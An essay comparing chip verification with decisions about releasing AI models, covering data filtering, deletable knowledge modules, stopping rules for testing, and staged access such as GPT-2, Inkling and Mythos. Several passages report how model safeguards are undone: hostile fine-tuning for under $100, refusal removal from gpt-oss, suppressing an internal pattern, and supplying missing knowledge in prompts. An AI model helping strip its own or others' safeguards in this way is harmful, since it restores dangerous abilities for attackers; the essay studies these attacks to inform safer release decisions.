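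It is also hard to establish what is already available. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models had been about four months behind the best closed ones on its combined index. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, put the gap at four to six months on public tests, but eight to ten on tests with secret questions. One likely reason is that developers can train their models on public questions, deliberately or by accident. A developer that measures the baseline with public tests may therefore overestimate competing open-weight models, and so underestimate how much its own release adds.

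Even a fair test may measure the wrong ability. In the summer of 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported one security firm's view that the open-weight model GLM-5.2 had matched Anthropic's Mythos. Fortune (2026) noted that the firm's researchers seemed to mean only that GLM-5.2 could spot many of the same software flaws, as several other public models could. Unlike those models, Mythos could also combine flaws into a working attack by itself. A developer would have been badly wrong to use the report to argue that a model as strong as Mythos would add nothing new.

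Using both standards is probably best. Marginal risk is a reasonable test well below a dangerous level, where an expensive study of each small improvement would be wasteful. Above a fixed limit, the developer should refuse to publish, regardless of what its competitors have done. The drawback is that the developer will sometimes withhold a model when an equally dangerous one is already public. But without a fixed limit, each company can justify its release by pointing to the others, and no single release will be judged to have gone too far.

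### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the weights

Altered copies would be less worrying if a model's protection survived the alteration. Developers have mostly tried to add this protection after the main training, by teaching the model to refuse or by "unlearning", which is further training meant to make it forget a subject. Casper and colleagues report that the inventors of these methods often claim they withstand thousands of examples of hostile training. When other researchers attack the same methods, the best withstand only several hundred steps (small adjustments of the weights). Methods that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

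The likely reason is that these methods hide knowledge without removing it. A more promising approach is to keep the knowledge out from the start by filtering the training text. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on text without material related to biological threats. A search for suspicious words flagged about 8% of the documents. The strictest filter removed them all, while a milder one used a small AI model to put some of the harmless ones back. Filtering added less than 1% to the computing needed for training.

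The filtered models did much worse on questions about biological threats and about as well as before on unrelated subjects. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of hostile fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times as much as models protected by the best methods applied after training. Ordinary fine-tuning on unrelated text didn't bring the knowledge back, though it quickly undid the other protections. This matters because most people who fine-tune a model don't want to make it dangerous.

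Filtering failed in a different way when O'Brien and colleagues gave the models a passage containing the answer. The filtered models used it about as well as the unfiltered ones. A person could supply such passages by connecting the model to a search engine. One of the unlearning methods helped here, but no combination of defences stopped an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text. Developers who rely on filtering should also test their models with the missing information in the prompt.

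Ten thousand steps is also not many. O'Brien and colleagues ran their attacks in about 17 hours on two processors, and *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that one such attack would cost less than $100. Good training text may be a bigger obstacle than computing. The dataset used in the attack came from a project that cost over $200,000, and it was a fairly harmless substitute for text about real weapons, which would be harder to collect. But nobody has measured how much that would hinder a determined group.

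Maiwald and colleagues, some of them at UK AISI, also tested filtering on models that work with proteins instead of words. They removed viral proteins from the training data of models with 8 million to 3 billion weights. The models became worse at tasks involving viruses but stayed about as good at other tasks, and the effect was stronger in larger models. Fine-tuning on the missing proteins restored almost all of the lost performance. Larger models took more computing to fine-tune, but even the largest cost no more than about $80. Developers usually publish the weights of such models, and several have used this kind of filtering as their main safeguard.

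Partial filtering of training data may achieve nothing. OpenAI filtered hazardous biology from gpt-oss's training data and also roughly halved the amount of text from several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues compared it with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been halved in this way. After the team removed refusals from both models, gpt-oss did about as well in biology as its general ability would predict. Casper and colleagues suggest that filtering works when developers remove an entire scientific field, but not for a narrow topic or for tendencies such as abusive language. They also doubt whether it can separate closely related abilities, such as attacking and defending a computer network.

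Researchers have since tried to make filtering more precise and harder to undo. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, remove individual words and passages and keep the rest of the document. They consider filtering safer than protections added after training, as long as those protections remain so weak. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, also use the removed documents during training. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they add one that makes the model worse at predicting this text. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, and measured how much medical text an attacker would need to make a protected model predict medical papers as well as an unfiltered one. The results below are for models with about a billion weights.

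| Protection | Medical text needed to undo it |
|---|---|
| Filtering whole documents | 0.10 million tokens |
| The same filtering, with unlearning afterwards | 0.15 million tokens |
| Filtering individual words and passages | 0.23 million tokens |
| Filtering whole documents, with suppression during training | 2.09 million tokens |

Suppression made the attack about twenty times as long, and its advantage grew with model size. But 2 million tokens is only about fifteen books of text, or 0.01% of the model's training data. Glarou and Jaggi acknowledge that this is small in absolute terms, and that every method they tried eventually failed. Their figures are far lower than the 300 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, mainly because the two teams measured different things. Teaching a model to predict medical prose is easier than teaching it to answer difficult questions about biological threats.

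### A module the developer can delete

Filtering also removes knowledge that vaccine researchers and security teams need. To serve them, a developer has to train a second, unfiltered model, which is too expensive for the largest models. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) tried to get both versions from a single training run in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, a project of the research company AE Studio with Anthropic.

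Researchers added a small group of extra units, called a module, to each layer of the network for every sensitive subject. The model trains on general text in the usual way. When it trains on text about virology, for example, the virology module always learns, but the shared part of the network learns only some of the time. Much of the specialised knowledge therefore collects in the module. The developer can delete the module before publishing the weights and keep the complete version for trusted users.

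The team tried this on a model with 800 million weights and four modules, for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. Deleting a module removed its subject about as thoroughly as filtering would have, with little effect on general performance. The method remained about as effective as filtering in models of up to 5 billion weights. It did better than filtering when the researchers removed the subject labels from half of the training text, a more realistic test because nobody can label trillions of words perfectly. In that test, the filtered model performed as well in the forbidden subjects as an ordinary model does after 85% of its training. The modular model performed as well as an ordinary model does after 60%, which is a clear improvement but still leaves much of the forbidden knowledge in place.

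The modular models also resisted hostile fine-tuning about as well as filtered ones, but the test used a weak attacker. Roland and colleagues gave the attacker about half a million tokens of text, roughly one six-hundredth of the amount in *Deep Ignorance*, and they expect a stronger attacker could recover part of the knowledge. They also haven't tested whether the separation survives the later training that turns a base model into a useful assistant. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* adds that the company has not used the method in any of its products and may never do so. Some dangerous knowledge may be too entangled with ordinary knowledge for any method to separate the two.

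Roland and colleagues also note that larger models lose more of a deleted subject, compared with an ordinary model of the same size, but are still better at it than smaller models. A developer therefore can't assume that a method which made a small model safe enough will do the same for its next, larger one, and still has to test the finished model at the gate.

For now, these protections can delay attackers and raise their costs, and they are quite good at preventing accidental harm. But if a protection can be undone for $80, a developer should assume that someone will undo it, so these protections don't justify publishing a model that would be unacceptable without them.

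### Why a pass can expire

Like the RP2350, a chip can pass its tests and still turn out to be vulnerable when attackers invent new methods, but it doesn't gain new functions over time. A published model can become more capable without any work by its developer, because other people keep improving the tools and training methods that they can apply to it.

The gpt-oss study contains a likely example. When the model failed at hacking tasks, it was usually because it wasted time on slow commands, misused its tools, ignored hints or gave up on promising approaches, rather than because it lacked knowledge of security. Wallace and colleagues ran the model with fairly simple software, and they cite earlier work in which better software helped by keeping track of progress and dividing the task among several copies of a model. Someone who wrote such software in 2026 could use it with the 2025 weights.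 The low scores were correct when OpenAI measured them, but they partly reflected the software of the time.

New training data can have the same effect. The OpenAI team noted that it had not tried restoring the biology documents the company had filtered out, which might have raised the model's abilities more than the team's own training did. Casper and colleagues describe cases in which a little fine-tuning, or letting a model reason for longer, raised its abilities well above what the developer had advertised. They write that researchers poorly understand such hidden abilities in open-weight models.

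Compression can also let more people run a model. The original version of Inkling needs about 2 terabytes of processor memory, but according to Hugging Face, the company Unsloth has made a version that is 86% smaller, though less accurate. A developer's safety argument that depends on the cost of running a model may therefore not stay valid for long.

A model can also become less dangerous after its release, once companies have repaired the software flaws it can find. Thinking Machines makes this point about models that a developer has held back, which may become safe to publish as defences improve. A decision to withhold a model can therefore become outdated, just as an approval can.

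A published model's abilities can grow, so a developer should leave a margin between the model's score and the limit. To estimate how large the margin should be, it could take an open-weight model from a year or two earlier, run it with the best current tools and fine-tuning, and compare the result with the model's scores at release. If the old model has gained ten points, a new one that scores only two points below the limit has too small a margin.

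The record of a pass should also include the date, the tools the testers used and the attacker's budget they assumed, so that anyone can repeat the tests when better tools exist. If the model fails a later test, the developer can't recall it, but can warn the people who will have to defend against it and will know not to use the old scores as the baseline for the next release.

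## Deciding when to stop testing

A team has to stop testing at some point, even though it can always run another test and no number of tests proves that a chip or a model has no serious flaw left. Albin's *Nuts and Bolts of Core and SoC Verification* describes how projects at the chipmaker Motorola decided when to stop around 2000 (an SoC, or system on a chip, combines many blocks in one product). Albin writes that many verification engineers are compulsively honest, so the question "are we done?" sometimes gets them in trouble. Some Motorola projects looked for 40 billion random test cycles without a bug. Others looked at whether they had completed the planned tests, met their coverage goals or begun to find fewer bugs. Albin also lists the arrival of a certain date as a criterion. Most projects combined several of these.

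None of these criteria accounts for how much damage a missed flaw would do. A chip for a toy and a chip for a pacemaker could both run for 40 billion cycles without a bug, but the pacemaker chip should get more testing. To work out how much more, a team has to compare the cost of another week of testing with the loss it might prevent.

### What another week of testing is worth

Suppose that when the last round of testing begins, the product has a chance p₀ of containing a serious flaw. The tests find such flaws at a steady rate λ (the Greek letter lambda), and the team fixes whatever it finds. The chance that a flaw exists and the tests have still missed it after t weeks is

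p(t) = p₀ · e^(−λt)

where e is a constant of about 2.718. If λ is 0.1 a week, each week removes about a tenth of the remaining risk, so the risk halves roughly every seven weeks.

The team also needs to put a money value on L, the loss if a flaw escapes, and c, the cost of one more week of testing. The weekly cost includes the testers' pay, the computers, and whatever people lose by not having the product yet. *Some Graphical Aids for Deciding When to Stop Testing Software* (1990), from Bell Labs, counts lost business among the costs of testing and dissatisfied customers among the costs of releasing.

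Another week costs c. It saves about λ · p(t) · L, because it removes a share λ of the remaining chance of losing L. The saving shrinks as the risk falls, and testing pays until the two amounts are equal:

λ · p(t) · L = c

The residual risk, the chance that a serious flaw remains when testing stops, is therefore c/(λL). Replacing p(t) with p₀ · e^(−λt) and solving for the time gives the stopping point T:

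T = (1/λ) · ln(λ · p₀ · L / c)

where ln is the natural logarithm. If λ · p₀ · L is smaller than c at the start, even the first week costs more than it saves, and T is zero.

Software engineers have used rules like this for decades. *When Should One Stop Testing Software?* (2016) explains one that Dalal and Mallows published in 1988. In its simplest version, the expected number of bugs left when testing stops has the same form as c/(λL), except that it is a count of bugs rather than the chance of one. The article tries the rule on a simulated program with 1,250 bugs, where fixing a bug after release costs a fifth of a day's testing more than fixing it before. Under the rule, testing stops after 82 days, with 989 bugs found and an estimated 261 left. If the extra cost were a full day's testing, the same formula would leave about 52.

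*Non Homogeneous Poisson Process Model based Optimal Modular Software Testing* (2009) describes the extreme cases of a similar model by Goel and Okumoto. It is best not to test if testing or delay is very expensive, and it tends to be best not to use the system if fixing a fault after release is very expensive compared with the system's usefulness.

In *Design Reliability*, a 1998 IBM study, Malka and Ziv applied these methods to the bug records of two processors. They argued that a chip team could calculate the best release date from the estimated rate of bugs after release, the cost of those bugs, and the cost of delay.

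### A chip and three model releases

All the figures in this example are invented. Every product starts with an even chance of containing a serious flaw (p₀ = 0.5). λ is 0.1 a week, and each week of testing and delay costs $2 million.

For a chip nearing tapeout, suppose L is $60 million, enough for a respin and some months of lost sales. The first week of testing then saves about $3 million and costs $2 million, so it is worth doing. After about four weeks, the weekly saving has fallen to $2 million and the team should stop, even though there is still a 33% chance of a serious flaw.

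Most chip designs need a respin, so the industry evidently accepts risks of this size, even though that seems reckless. Bentley explains in *Validating the Intel® Pentium® 4 Microprocessor* that Intel wanted the first samples to be able to start an operating system and run applications. Engineers could then look for the remaining bugs on real chips, and Intel approved the processor for production ten months after tapeout. At tapeout, L is the cost of finding a flaw in the maker's own laboratory, but at shipment L is much higher. *The Cost of SoC Bugs* lists missed market windows, liability and damage to the maker's reputation as costs that can far exceed the engineering work.

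If a serious flaw in an open-weight release would cause $6 billion of damage, mostly to other people, the rule requires about 50 weeks of testing and leaves a residual risk of 0.33%.

A hosted model with the same flaw might do less damage, because the developer can repair it or switch it off. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) relies on developers correcting a deployment within a month of discovering that its risk is too high. If they noticed the problem immediately, and the harm would otherwise have built up evenly over ten months, they would avert 90% of it. L would then fall to $600 million, and the developer could stop testing after about 27 weeks. But assuming evenly spread harm is generous, because a later fix doesn't stop someone who got what they needed from the model on the first day.

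In the last case, a developer releases open weights when people can already download similar ones. If the new release would add 5% of the $6 billion, its marginal risk is $300 million and the developer can stop testing after about 20 weeks.

| Product (invented figures) | Loss L | Weeks of testing | Residual risk | Cost of testing and delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip at tapeout | $60 million | 4 | 33% | $8 million |
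| Open weights | $6 billion | 50 | 0.33% | $100 million |
| Hosted model | $600 million | 27 | 3.3% | $54 million |
| Open weights, similar ones already public | $300 million | 20 | 6.7% | $40 million |

The residual risk multiplied by the loss is $20 million in every row because L cancels out of the formula, leaving c/λ. The rule makes a flaw rarer in proportion to the damage it would do. If the open-weight developer stopped after four weeks, like the chip team, the expected loss would be a third of $6 billion, or $2 billion.

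The example also makes Motorola's calendar date look more reasonable. If the chip team stops between the second and seventh weeks, its total expected cost stays within $1 million of the minimum, so it can accept a product launch deadline in that period. The open-weight developer has less freedom, because stopping at 30 weeks instead of 50 would save $40 million in testing and delay but add about $130 million in expected losses.

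The 5% in the last case needs the most scrutiny, because a developer who wants to publish has a reason to choose a low figure. If the release added 50% of the loss rather than 5%, stopping after 20 weeks would leave an expected loss of $200 million instead of $20 million.

### What a clean test result means

The residual risks in the table are forecasts from before testing starts, when the team may still find the flaw and fix it. If the chip team tests for four weeks and finds nothing, the chance of a flaw is 40%, higher than the forecast 33%, because the chance was 50% at the start and the tests would miss an existing flaw two times in three. A team that has found nothing should therefore test a little longer, for a total of about 7 weeks with the chip and 57 weeks with the open weights.

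By the same reasoning, a team could stop testing as soon as it had found and fixed the flaw, but only if there were no others. In practice, one serious flaw may be a sign of more. *Stopping rules for operational testing of safety-critical software* describes a cautious regulator who first wants proof that the team has removed the fault, and then counts only the time the system has run without failure since the last fix. This is a sensible rule for model weights too, because retraining a model to correct one fault can change its behaviour elsewhere.

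### Flaws that no test will find

So far, the risk falls towards zero if the team tests for long enough. This is too optimistic, because some flaws will escape every test the team knows how to run. Suppose there is an additional chance u that the product contains such a flaw. The total risk after t weeks is then about

u + p₀ · e^(−λt)

The stopping point stays the same because another week of testing doesn't reduce u, but the expected loss is higher. With u at 0.02 and a loss of $6 billion, $120 million of expected loss remains however long testing lasts. A second fifty weeks would cost another $100 million and save less than $20 million.

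The developer therefore has to decide whether to release the weights at all. Testing and delay cost $100 million, the detectable flaws leave an expected loss of $20 million, and the undetectable ones add $120 million. The developer should publish only if a flawless release today would be worth more than about $240 million to the developer and the public together. Otherwise, this is the extreme case in Goel and Okumoto's model, where the best choice is not to use the system. The same u adds only $12 million for the hosted model and $1.2 million for the chip, so their makers can mostly ignore it.

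Intel came close to shipping a flaw of this kind. The Pentium 4's multiplication circuit wrongly rounded the products of certain pairs of numbers, and Bentley calculates that random inputs had about one chance in 5 × 10²⁰ of triggering the fault. By tapeout, Intel's thousands of computers were simulating between five and six billion cycles a week. Even if every cycle had tried a new multiplication, they would have needed more than a billion years on average to hit the fault. Intel found it by formal verification, which Bentley believes caught about 20 bugs that none of the team's other checks before manufacture would have found.

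So u depends on the methods a team uses, and a new kind of test can reduce it when more of the same testing can't. Semiconductor Engineering's *Bug Escapes And The Definition Of Done* gives a smaller example, from a company that sells tools for this purpose. A block had reached 100% coverage after a few months of work. An engineer then plotted how full the block's data buffer was during the tests and saw that they all followed a similar pattern. The engineer wrote a new test that overfilled the buffer, emptied it and overfilled it again, and found a bug that would otherwise have reached the finished chip.

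A few weeks without a new bug may therefore mean only that the current tests have found all the bugs they can. An open-weight developer in that position would probably learn more from a new team of attackers or a different kind of fine-tuning than from another month of the same questions. Some of u will remain even then. *Report for NSF Workshop on AI for Electronic Design Automation* (2026) notes that critical bugs still escape from chip designs with "100% coverage", after decades of work on the problem. For published weights, u also has to include abilities that people will add with tools that don't exist yet.

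### Hosting first and deciding later

The stopping rule treats release as a single event, but a developer can also host the model, learn from its use and decide later whether to release the weights. Economists studied this kind of choice in the 1970s, when governments were deciding whether to build on land that could never be restored afterward.

*Environmental preservation, uncertainty, and irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) argued for more caution when environmental damage is irreversible and its cost uncertain. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) sets out the basic model. A landowner can develop land now, or preserve it and decide again in a second period, after learning what each use is worth. Development can't be reversed. In *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, Henry (1974) considered a ring road around Paris that would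 destroy public forests. He proved that a planner who replaces uncertain values with their averages will choose the irreversible option too often, even if the planner is indifferent to risk.

Another invented example illustrates the argument. An open release earns 10 in each of two periods, but there is a 10% chance that the model has a flaw causing a single loss of 200. Hosting earns 4 a period, but it causes no loss and reveals after one period whether the flaw exists.

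| Plan | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Open the weights now | 10 + 10 − 0.1 × 200 | 0 |
| Host for both periods, without learning | 4 + 4 | 8 |
| Host for one period, then open only if there is no flaw | 4 + 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 4 | 13.4 |

In the third plan, the developer opens the weights nine times in ten and otherwise keeps hosting. Learning makes hosting worth 5.4 more, an increase economists call the quasi-option value. *What's the Option?* (Traeger 2013) defines it as the value of learning for someone who has postponed the decision.

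Opening the weights now was already a bad plan with a possible loss of 200, so Henry's point is clearer if the loss is 100. Opening now is then worth 10 on average and hosting for both periods 8, so a developer who compares only these two averages will publish. But the best plan is to host first and then choose, which is still worth 13.4 because a developer who does this never suffers the loss.

In this version, waiting is worth 3.4 more than publishing now, although learning is still worth 5.4. The 3.4 is option value as the investment literature measures it. Fisher treated the two measures as equivalent, but Traeger shows that they measure different things. A developer choosing between publishing now and waiting should use the 3.4.

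Opening now is sometimes better than waiting. With the possible loss back at 200, if an open release earned more than about 22 a period instead of 10, opening now would be best despite the risk, because hosting for a period would give up too much. Bernanke's *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (1980) gives the general rule for business investment, which is that a firm should commit only when the expected loss from deferring exceeds the expected value of the information gained by waiting.

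### What a period of hosting can reveal

The weakest part of the case for waiting is the example's assumption that one period of hosting reveals whether the model has a flaw. If hosting exposes an existing flaw only half the time, a period without trouble lowers the chance of a flaw from 10% to about 5%. Opening the weights then earns 6 more than another period of hosting but carries an expected loss of more than 10. The developer should therefore keep hosting whether or not a flaw appears, so the information is worth nothing. With these figures, hosting has to expose at least 72% of flaws before it can change the decision. If it exposes 90%, the plan to host first is worth about 11.5.

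Hosting a model can expose some problems, such as a tendency to flatter users. But users of a hosted model can't alter the weights or escape monitoring, so a year of safe hosting is only weak evidence about what people would do with the weights if they were released. Charlier's *Effet irréversibilité et information endogène* examines the extreme case in which only the irreversible step produces new information, and shows that the usual argument for waiting can then fail. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, concludes that delay has no benefit if it can't reduce ignorance.

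Waiting can still be better than immediate release. In the original example, hosting forever is worth 8 and releasing the weights now is worth 0, even if the developer never learns anything. The developer can also use the time to attack its own weights without publishing them. A decision to wait should therefore come with a list of what the developer expects to find out and how each answer would change its plans.

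Focusing on the value of waiting can also distract from larger questions. According to the OECD, a 2002 study by Bulte and colleagues found that uncertainty justified preserving more tropical forest in Costa Rica, but that it mattered considerably less than ordinary problems of valuation, such as what the forest was worth to the rest of the world. Similarly, an AI developer probably has more to gain from a better estimate of the harm to outsiders than from a more elaborate model of its options.

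### How far to trust the inputs

Real teams don't know p₀, λ or L. Chip teams can at least estimate λ from their bug records. Malka and Ziv had a record of 719 bugs that random tests found in one processor over 68 billion simulated cycles. The best-fitting statistical model predicted the total number of bugs the team would have found three months later with an error of less than 1%.

Choosing the model was the difficult part. Malka and Ziv fitted three standard models to the same data and projected each to 120 billion cycles. The predicted totals were fairly close, from 756 to 886 bugs. But the expected time to the next failure, which matters most to a team deciding whether to stop, ranged from 355 million to 4.3 billion cycles, a twelvefold difference. On the second processor, bugs began to appear faster when the team started testing a major new function, so even a good estimate of λ can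 become outdated.

A developer worried about one catastrophic ability has no record of 719 similar discoveries to fit a curve to. Malka and Ziv also note that chip tests stress a design much harder than normal operation does, so one cycle of testing is equivalent to many cycles of use. With open weights, use may stress the model harder than testing does, because thousands of people can attack it for years, while the developer's team has only weeks.

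The effect of a wrong estimate depends on which figure is wrong. The table below changes one assumption at a time in the invented open-weight example.

| Assumption | Weeks of testing | Residual risk |
|---|---|---|
| Original figures | 50 | 0.33% |
| p₀ is 0.25 instead of 0.5 | 43 | 0.33% |
| L is $60 billion instead of $6 billion | 73 | 0.033% |
| λ is 0.05 instead of 0.1 | 86 | 0.67% |
| λ is 0.02 instead of 0.1 | 170 | 1.7% |

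A tenfold error in L changes the stopping point by 23 weeks, because the formula uses the logarithm of L. An error in λ affects the stopping point much more. But the decision whether to release at all is very sensitive to L. If L is $60 billion, a 2% chance of an undetectable flaw means an expected loss of $1.2 billion.

Weak tests can also make the formula misleading. If λ were only 0.05 for the chip, the first week of testing would save $1.5 million and cost $2 million, so following the formula would mean not testing at all. That may be acceptable for a chip, but a very low λ for model weights would be a reason to invent better tests or keep the weights private, since releasing them untested would leave the full initial risk in place.

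Because the inputs are so uncertain, the formula may be most useful in reverse. A developer who plans to test for ten weeks, and accepts the other invented figures, is acting as if a serious flaw would cost about $109 million. A reviewer can then ask whether that figure is believable. Settling the figures early also helps. Intel's team agreed on its tapeout criteria more than a year ahead, and Bentley warns against waiting until tapeout is close to set them. By then, a team is tempted to pick whatever value of λ gives the planned date.

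### Losses without a ceiling

A chip company can put a rough upper limit on L by adding up replacements, lost sales and legal claims. The possible harm from a model that helps someone start an epidemic has no obvious limit. The expected loss from undetectable flaws grows in proportion to L and eventually outweighs any benefit. The calculation then depends almost entirely on two guesses, a tiny probability and an enormous loss.

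*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) calls for rigorous cost-benefit analysis of weight releases, but says it would be irresponsible to publish a model capable of creating weapons of mass destruction. This combination is reasonable, because a developer can weigh costs and benefits when the possible losses are large but familiar, and use a fixed limit when they are unfamiliar. For example, it might refuse to publish while the chance of a catastrophic flaw is above one in a thousand. With the invented values of p₀ and λ, the chance would fall to that limit after about 62 weeks of testing. But if u is 2%, no amount of testing will bring it that low, and the weights should stay private.

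With a limit on the probability of catastrophe, the developer doesn't have to put a price on catastrophe, but it still has to estimate the probability. Choosing the limit also involves weighing harms and benefits, even if nobody writes that judgment down.

### When waiting does harm

Delay hurts people who would have used the model well, so c should include their losses as well as the developer's lost revenue. If their losses raise c from $2 million to $10 million a week, the open-weight developer should stop testing after 34 weeks instead of 50 and accept a residual risk of 1.7%.

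Some of these losses are permanent. Suppose a downloadable model could help clinics without reliable internet diagnose a disease. Patients who died during a fifty-week delay would gain nothing from the model's later release. Sunstein (2010) observes that any loss is in a sense irreversible, because time moves in only one direction. So a developer who defends a delay on the grounds that release is irreversible also has to argue that the harm from releasing would be larger, more likely or harder to limit than the harm from waiting.

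The OECD makes a similar point about climate policy. A government that waits for better science avoids spending money it can't recover, but the warming continues and may be irreversible too. The OECD therefore recommends counting the damage from waiting as well.

Assuming a steady weekly loss from delay also leaves out deadlines. *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments*, a forum post, notes that delay often reduces the benefits gradually but sometimes means missing an important opportunity altogether. In the version of the hosting example with a possible loss of 100, waiting was worth 3.4 more than opening now. If immediate release also offered a one-time benefit of 5, for example because researchers needed the weights during an epidemic, opening now would be better.

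Commey (2026) points out in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* that withholding a model delays only people who have no other way to get a similar one. Suppose criminals could get a comparable model within two months by stealing it or using a less careful provider, while a hospital's security staff would have to wait a year for an approved product. Keeping the weights private would then give the criminals a ten-month advantage. In Commey's mathematical model, restriction favours attackers whenever they find substitutes faster than defenders do.

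Commey compares four policies, from controlled access to almost unrestricted publication, and finds that each is the best choice under some assumptions. Casual misuse, irreversible losses and defenders who are slow to use what they receive can all make publishing the worse choice, so the study doesn't conclude that developers should publish. A developer using the stopping rule should therefore estimate separately how soon attackers and defenders could get a similar model elsewhere. L should be lower if attackers could get one soon, because withholding the weights would prevent less harm, and c should be higher if defenders could not, because each week of delay harms them more.

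## Releasing in stages

Chip teams have several ways to learn about a design before they fully commit to it. AI developers do something similar when they give a few people access to a model before expanding access to more.

### Rehearsals for a chip

Two of the chip methods are used before tapeout. An emulator is a machine that runs the chip's logic much faster than ordinary simulation, while still letting engineers pause it and inspect any signal. An FPGA prototype is a circuit board on which configurable chips stand in for the new one. In *From Wooden Boards to White Gloves*, Rizzatti (2026) gives speeds of a few megahertz for emulators and tens or even hundreds of megahertz for prototypes. Work that takes a finished 2-gigahertz chip one minute would take nearly 17 hours on a 2-megahertz emulator and 20 minutes on a 100-megahertz prototype.

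Prototypes are better for trying out software and real equipment. *The Convergence of Emulation and Prototyping*, published by Aldec, which sells such tools, gives the example of a video port, where engineers capture single frames with an emulator but can drive a real device with a real video stream using a prototype. Emulators are better for finding the cause of a failure, because engineers can see little of what happens inside a prototype. However, preparing a design for an emulator takes hours, and a full set of emulators can cost millions of dollars, according to IEEE's *Hardware Emulation*. Neither method would have revealed the RP2350's leaking pins, because both reproduce a chip's logic but not its physical circuits.

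The cheapest way for a team to get silicon is a shared trial wafer, on which several customers split the cost of one mask set. Europractice's *TSMC RUN SCHEDULE 2026* (2026), from a European service that books places on such wafers, lists two runs a year for small designs on one 16-nanometre process. A design that reaches tapeout on 7 April should come back around 1 July as a batch of fewer than 200 chips. A team that misses the April run has to wait until 30 November. For a 12-nanometre process, Europractice charges €31,240 per square millimetre with a minimum of four square millimetres, so the smallest order costs about €125,000. A 400-square-millimetre processor would cost over €12 million at that rate, which is why shared wafers mostly suit small chips and individual blocks.

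Engineering samples are the first copies of the whole chip, and making them requires a mask set and a factory run. Google's *OpenTitan RTL freeze* (2023) announced that the security chip's design was complete and that the factory would first make a small batch for testing. Volume production began in February 2025, according to Google's *Fabrication begins for production OpenTitan silicon* (2025). Google's *OpenTitan shipping in production* (2026) reported that Chromebooks containing the chip were on sale by March 2026, nearly three years after the design was complete. During part of that time, a German research institute working on the project's side tested both the samples and the production chips against strong attacks. Kabakci's *Laboratory Security Evaluation of the OpenTitan Silicon Root of Trust* describes these tests, which led to several hardening measures for later tapeouts.

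A few samples can't show how many chips on a production wafer will work, so makers may start with a limited production run, risking only those wafers and the goodwill of the first customers. Some customers must do a trial run. The Trusted Access Program Office's *Dedicated Foundry Prototype Runs* states that this US defence office requires one before production, at the customer's expense.

### GPT-2 and the first staged release

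In AI, the practice goes back to GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) explains that the company feared people would use the model to mass-produce fake news and abusive posts. OpenAI published the smallest version, with 124 million weights, that month, larger ones in May and August, and the full version, with 1.5 billion weights, in November.

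Between releases, OpenAI gave four research partners access to the larger versions and watched online forums where people organise disinformation. It found some discussion of misuse, mostly from people without the skills to attempt it, and this had declined by mid-May. It acknowledged that it could not see what governments and skilled criminal groups were doing.

OpenAI divided the release by model size, so each stage was an open-weight release that nobody could reverse. The company learned how people used a weaker model without supervision, then had to guess how far that applied to a stronger one.

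### Thinking Machines' stages of access

Most developers now keep the model the same and change who can use it and how. Thinking Machines proposes a path with roughly five stages in the post explaining its July 2026 release of Inkling.

The first stage is limited inference access, in which a few chosen users can send requests to the model but can't change it. If these users defend computer networks, they can find and repair weaknesses before attackers have the same tool. The next stage, monitored general access, lets the developer see what kinds of misuse the public attempts.

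Hosted fine-tuning reveals more about a future weight release because customers change the model's behaviour. Thinking Machines points out that it also lets people build defences, citing the winning team in a US government contest, which fine-tuned a model to find and fix software flaws. The company acknowledges that fine-tuning allows worse misuse than ordinary requests do. It sells this service, so it has a commercial reason to recommend the stage, but hosted fine-tuning would belong in a staged release anyway.

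With white-box access, vetted researchers can examine a model's weights and internal activity. Researchers who did this with open models found that suppressing a single pattern in a model's internal activity removed its refusals, which they could not have learned from ordinary use.

Özcan and colleagues suggest two ways to give researchers access to a model. Those with verified credentials could download the weights, as medical databases allow with their data, or researchers could work with the model in a closed environment without getting the raw weights. Only access through a closed environment can be reversed. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, calls restricted downloads unreliable because a developer can't fully monitor whether a researcher has sent the files to somebody else.

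The last stage could be open weights, but Thinking Machines says the stages are "not a fixed sequence" that automatically ends there, and that each should widen access only when the evidence supports it. It says it hasn't settled what that evidence is. Its open questions include what would justify moving from one stage to the next, how uncertainty should affect the decision, which changes should pause progress, and how to measure whether society is ready. These are sensible things to learn, but the list doesn't yet have the pass criteria that would make it a gate. Thinking Machines plans to publish access criteria and stop conditions later.

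### Mythos Preview and the defenders

Anthropic tried the first of these stages on a large scale in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Its Project Glasswing programme gave access to organisations that maintain important software. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* lists Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase among the launch partners, mentions more than 40 others, and promises up to $100 million in usage credits for the model.

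Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by 22 May the company and its partners had found over ten thousand flaws that they rated high or critical. Anthropic also ran its own scan of open-source software. Reviewers, mostly outside security firms, checked 1,752 supposedly serious flaws from this scan and confirmed about 91% as real and 62% as serious.

Repairs were much slower. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to the volunteers and companies that maintain open-source software, and they had patched 75. Many of the flaws were still within the 90 days the industry usually allows before a flaw becomes public, and Anthropic thought its count had missed some patches. But a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked the company to send reports more slowly. This is the most useful thing the stage revealed, because it shows that the value of a head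 start depends on how fast people can make repairs. After five months, VulnCheck, a security company, found many discrepancies in Anthropic's published data, which still covered only a small fraction of the findings.

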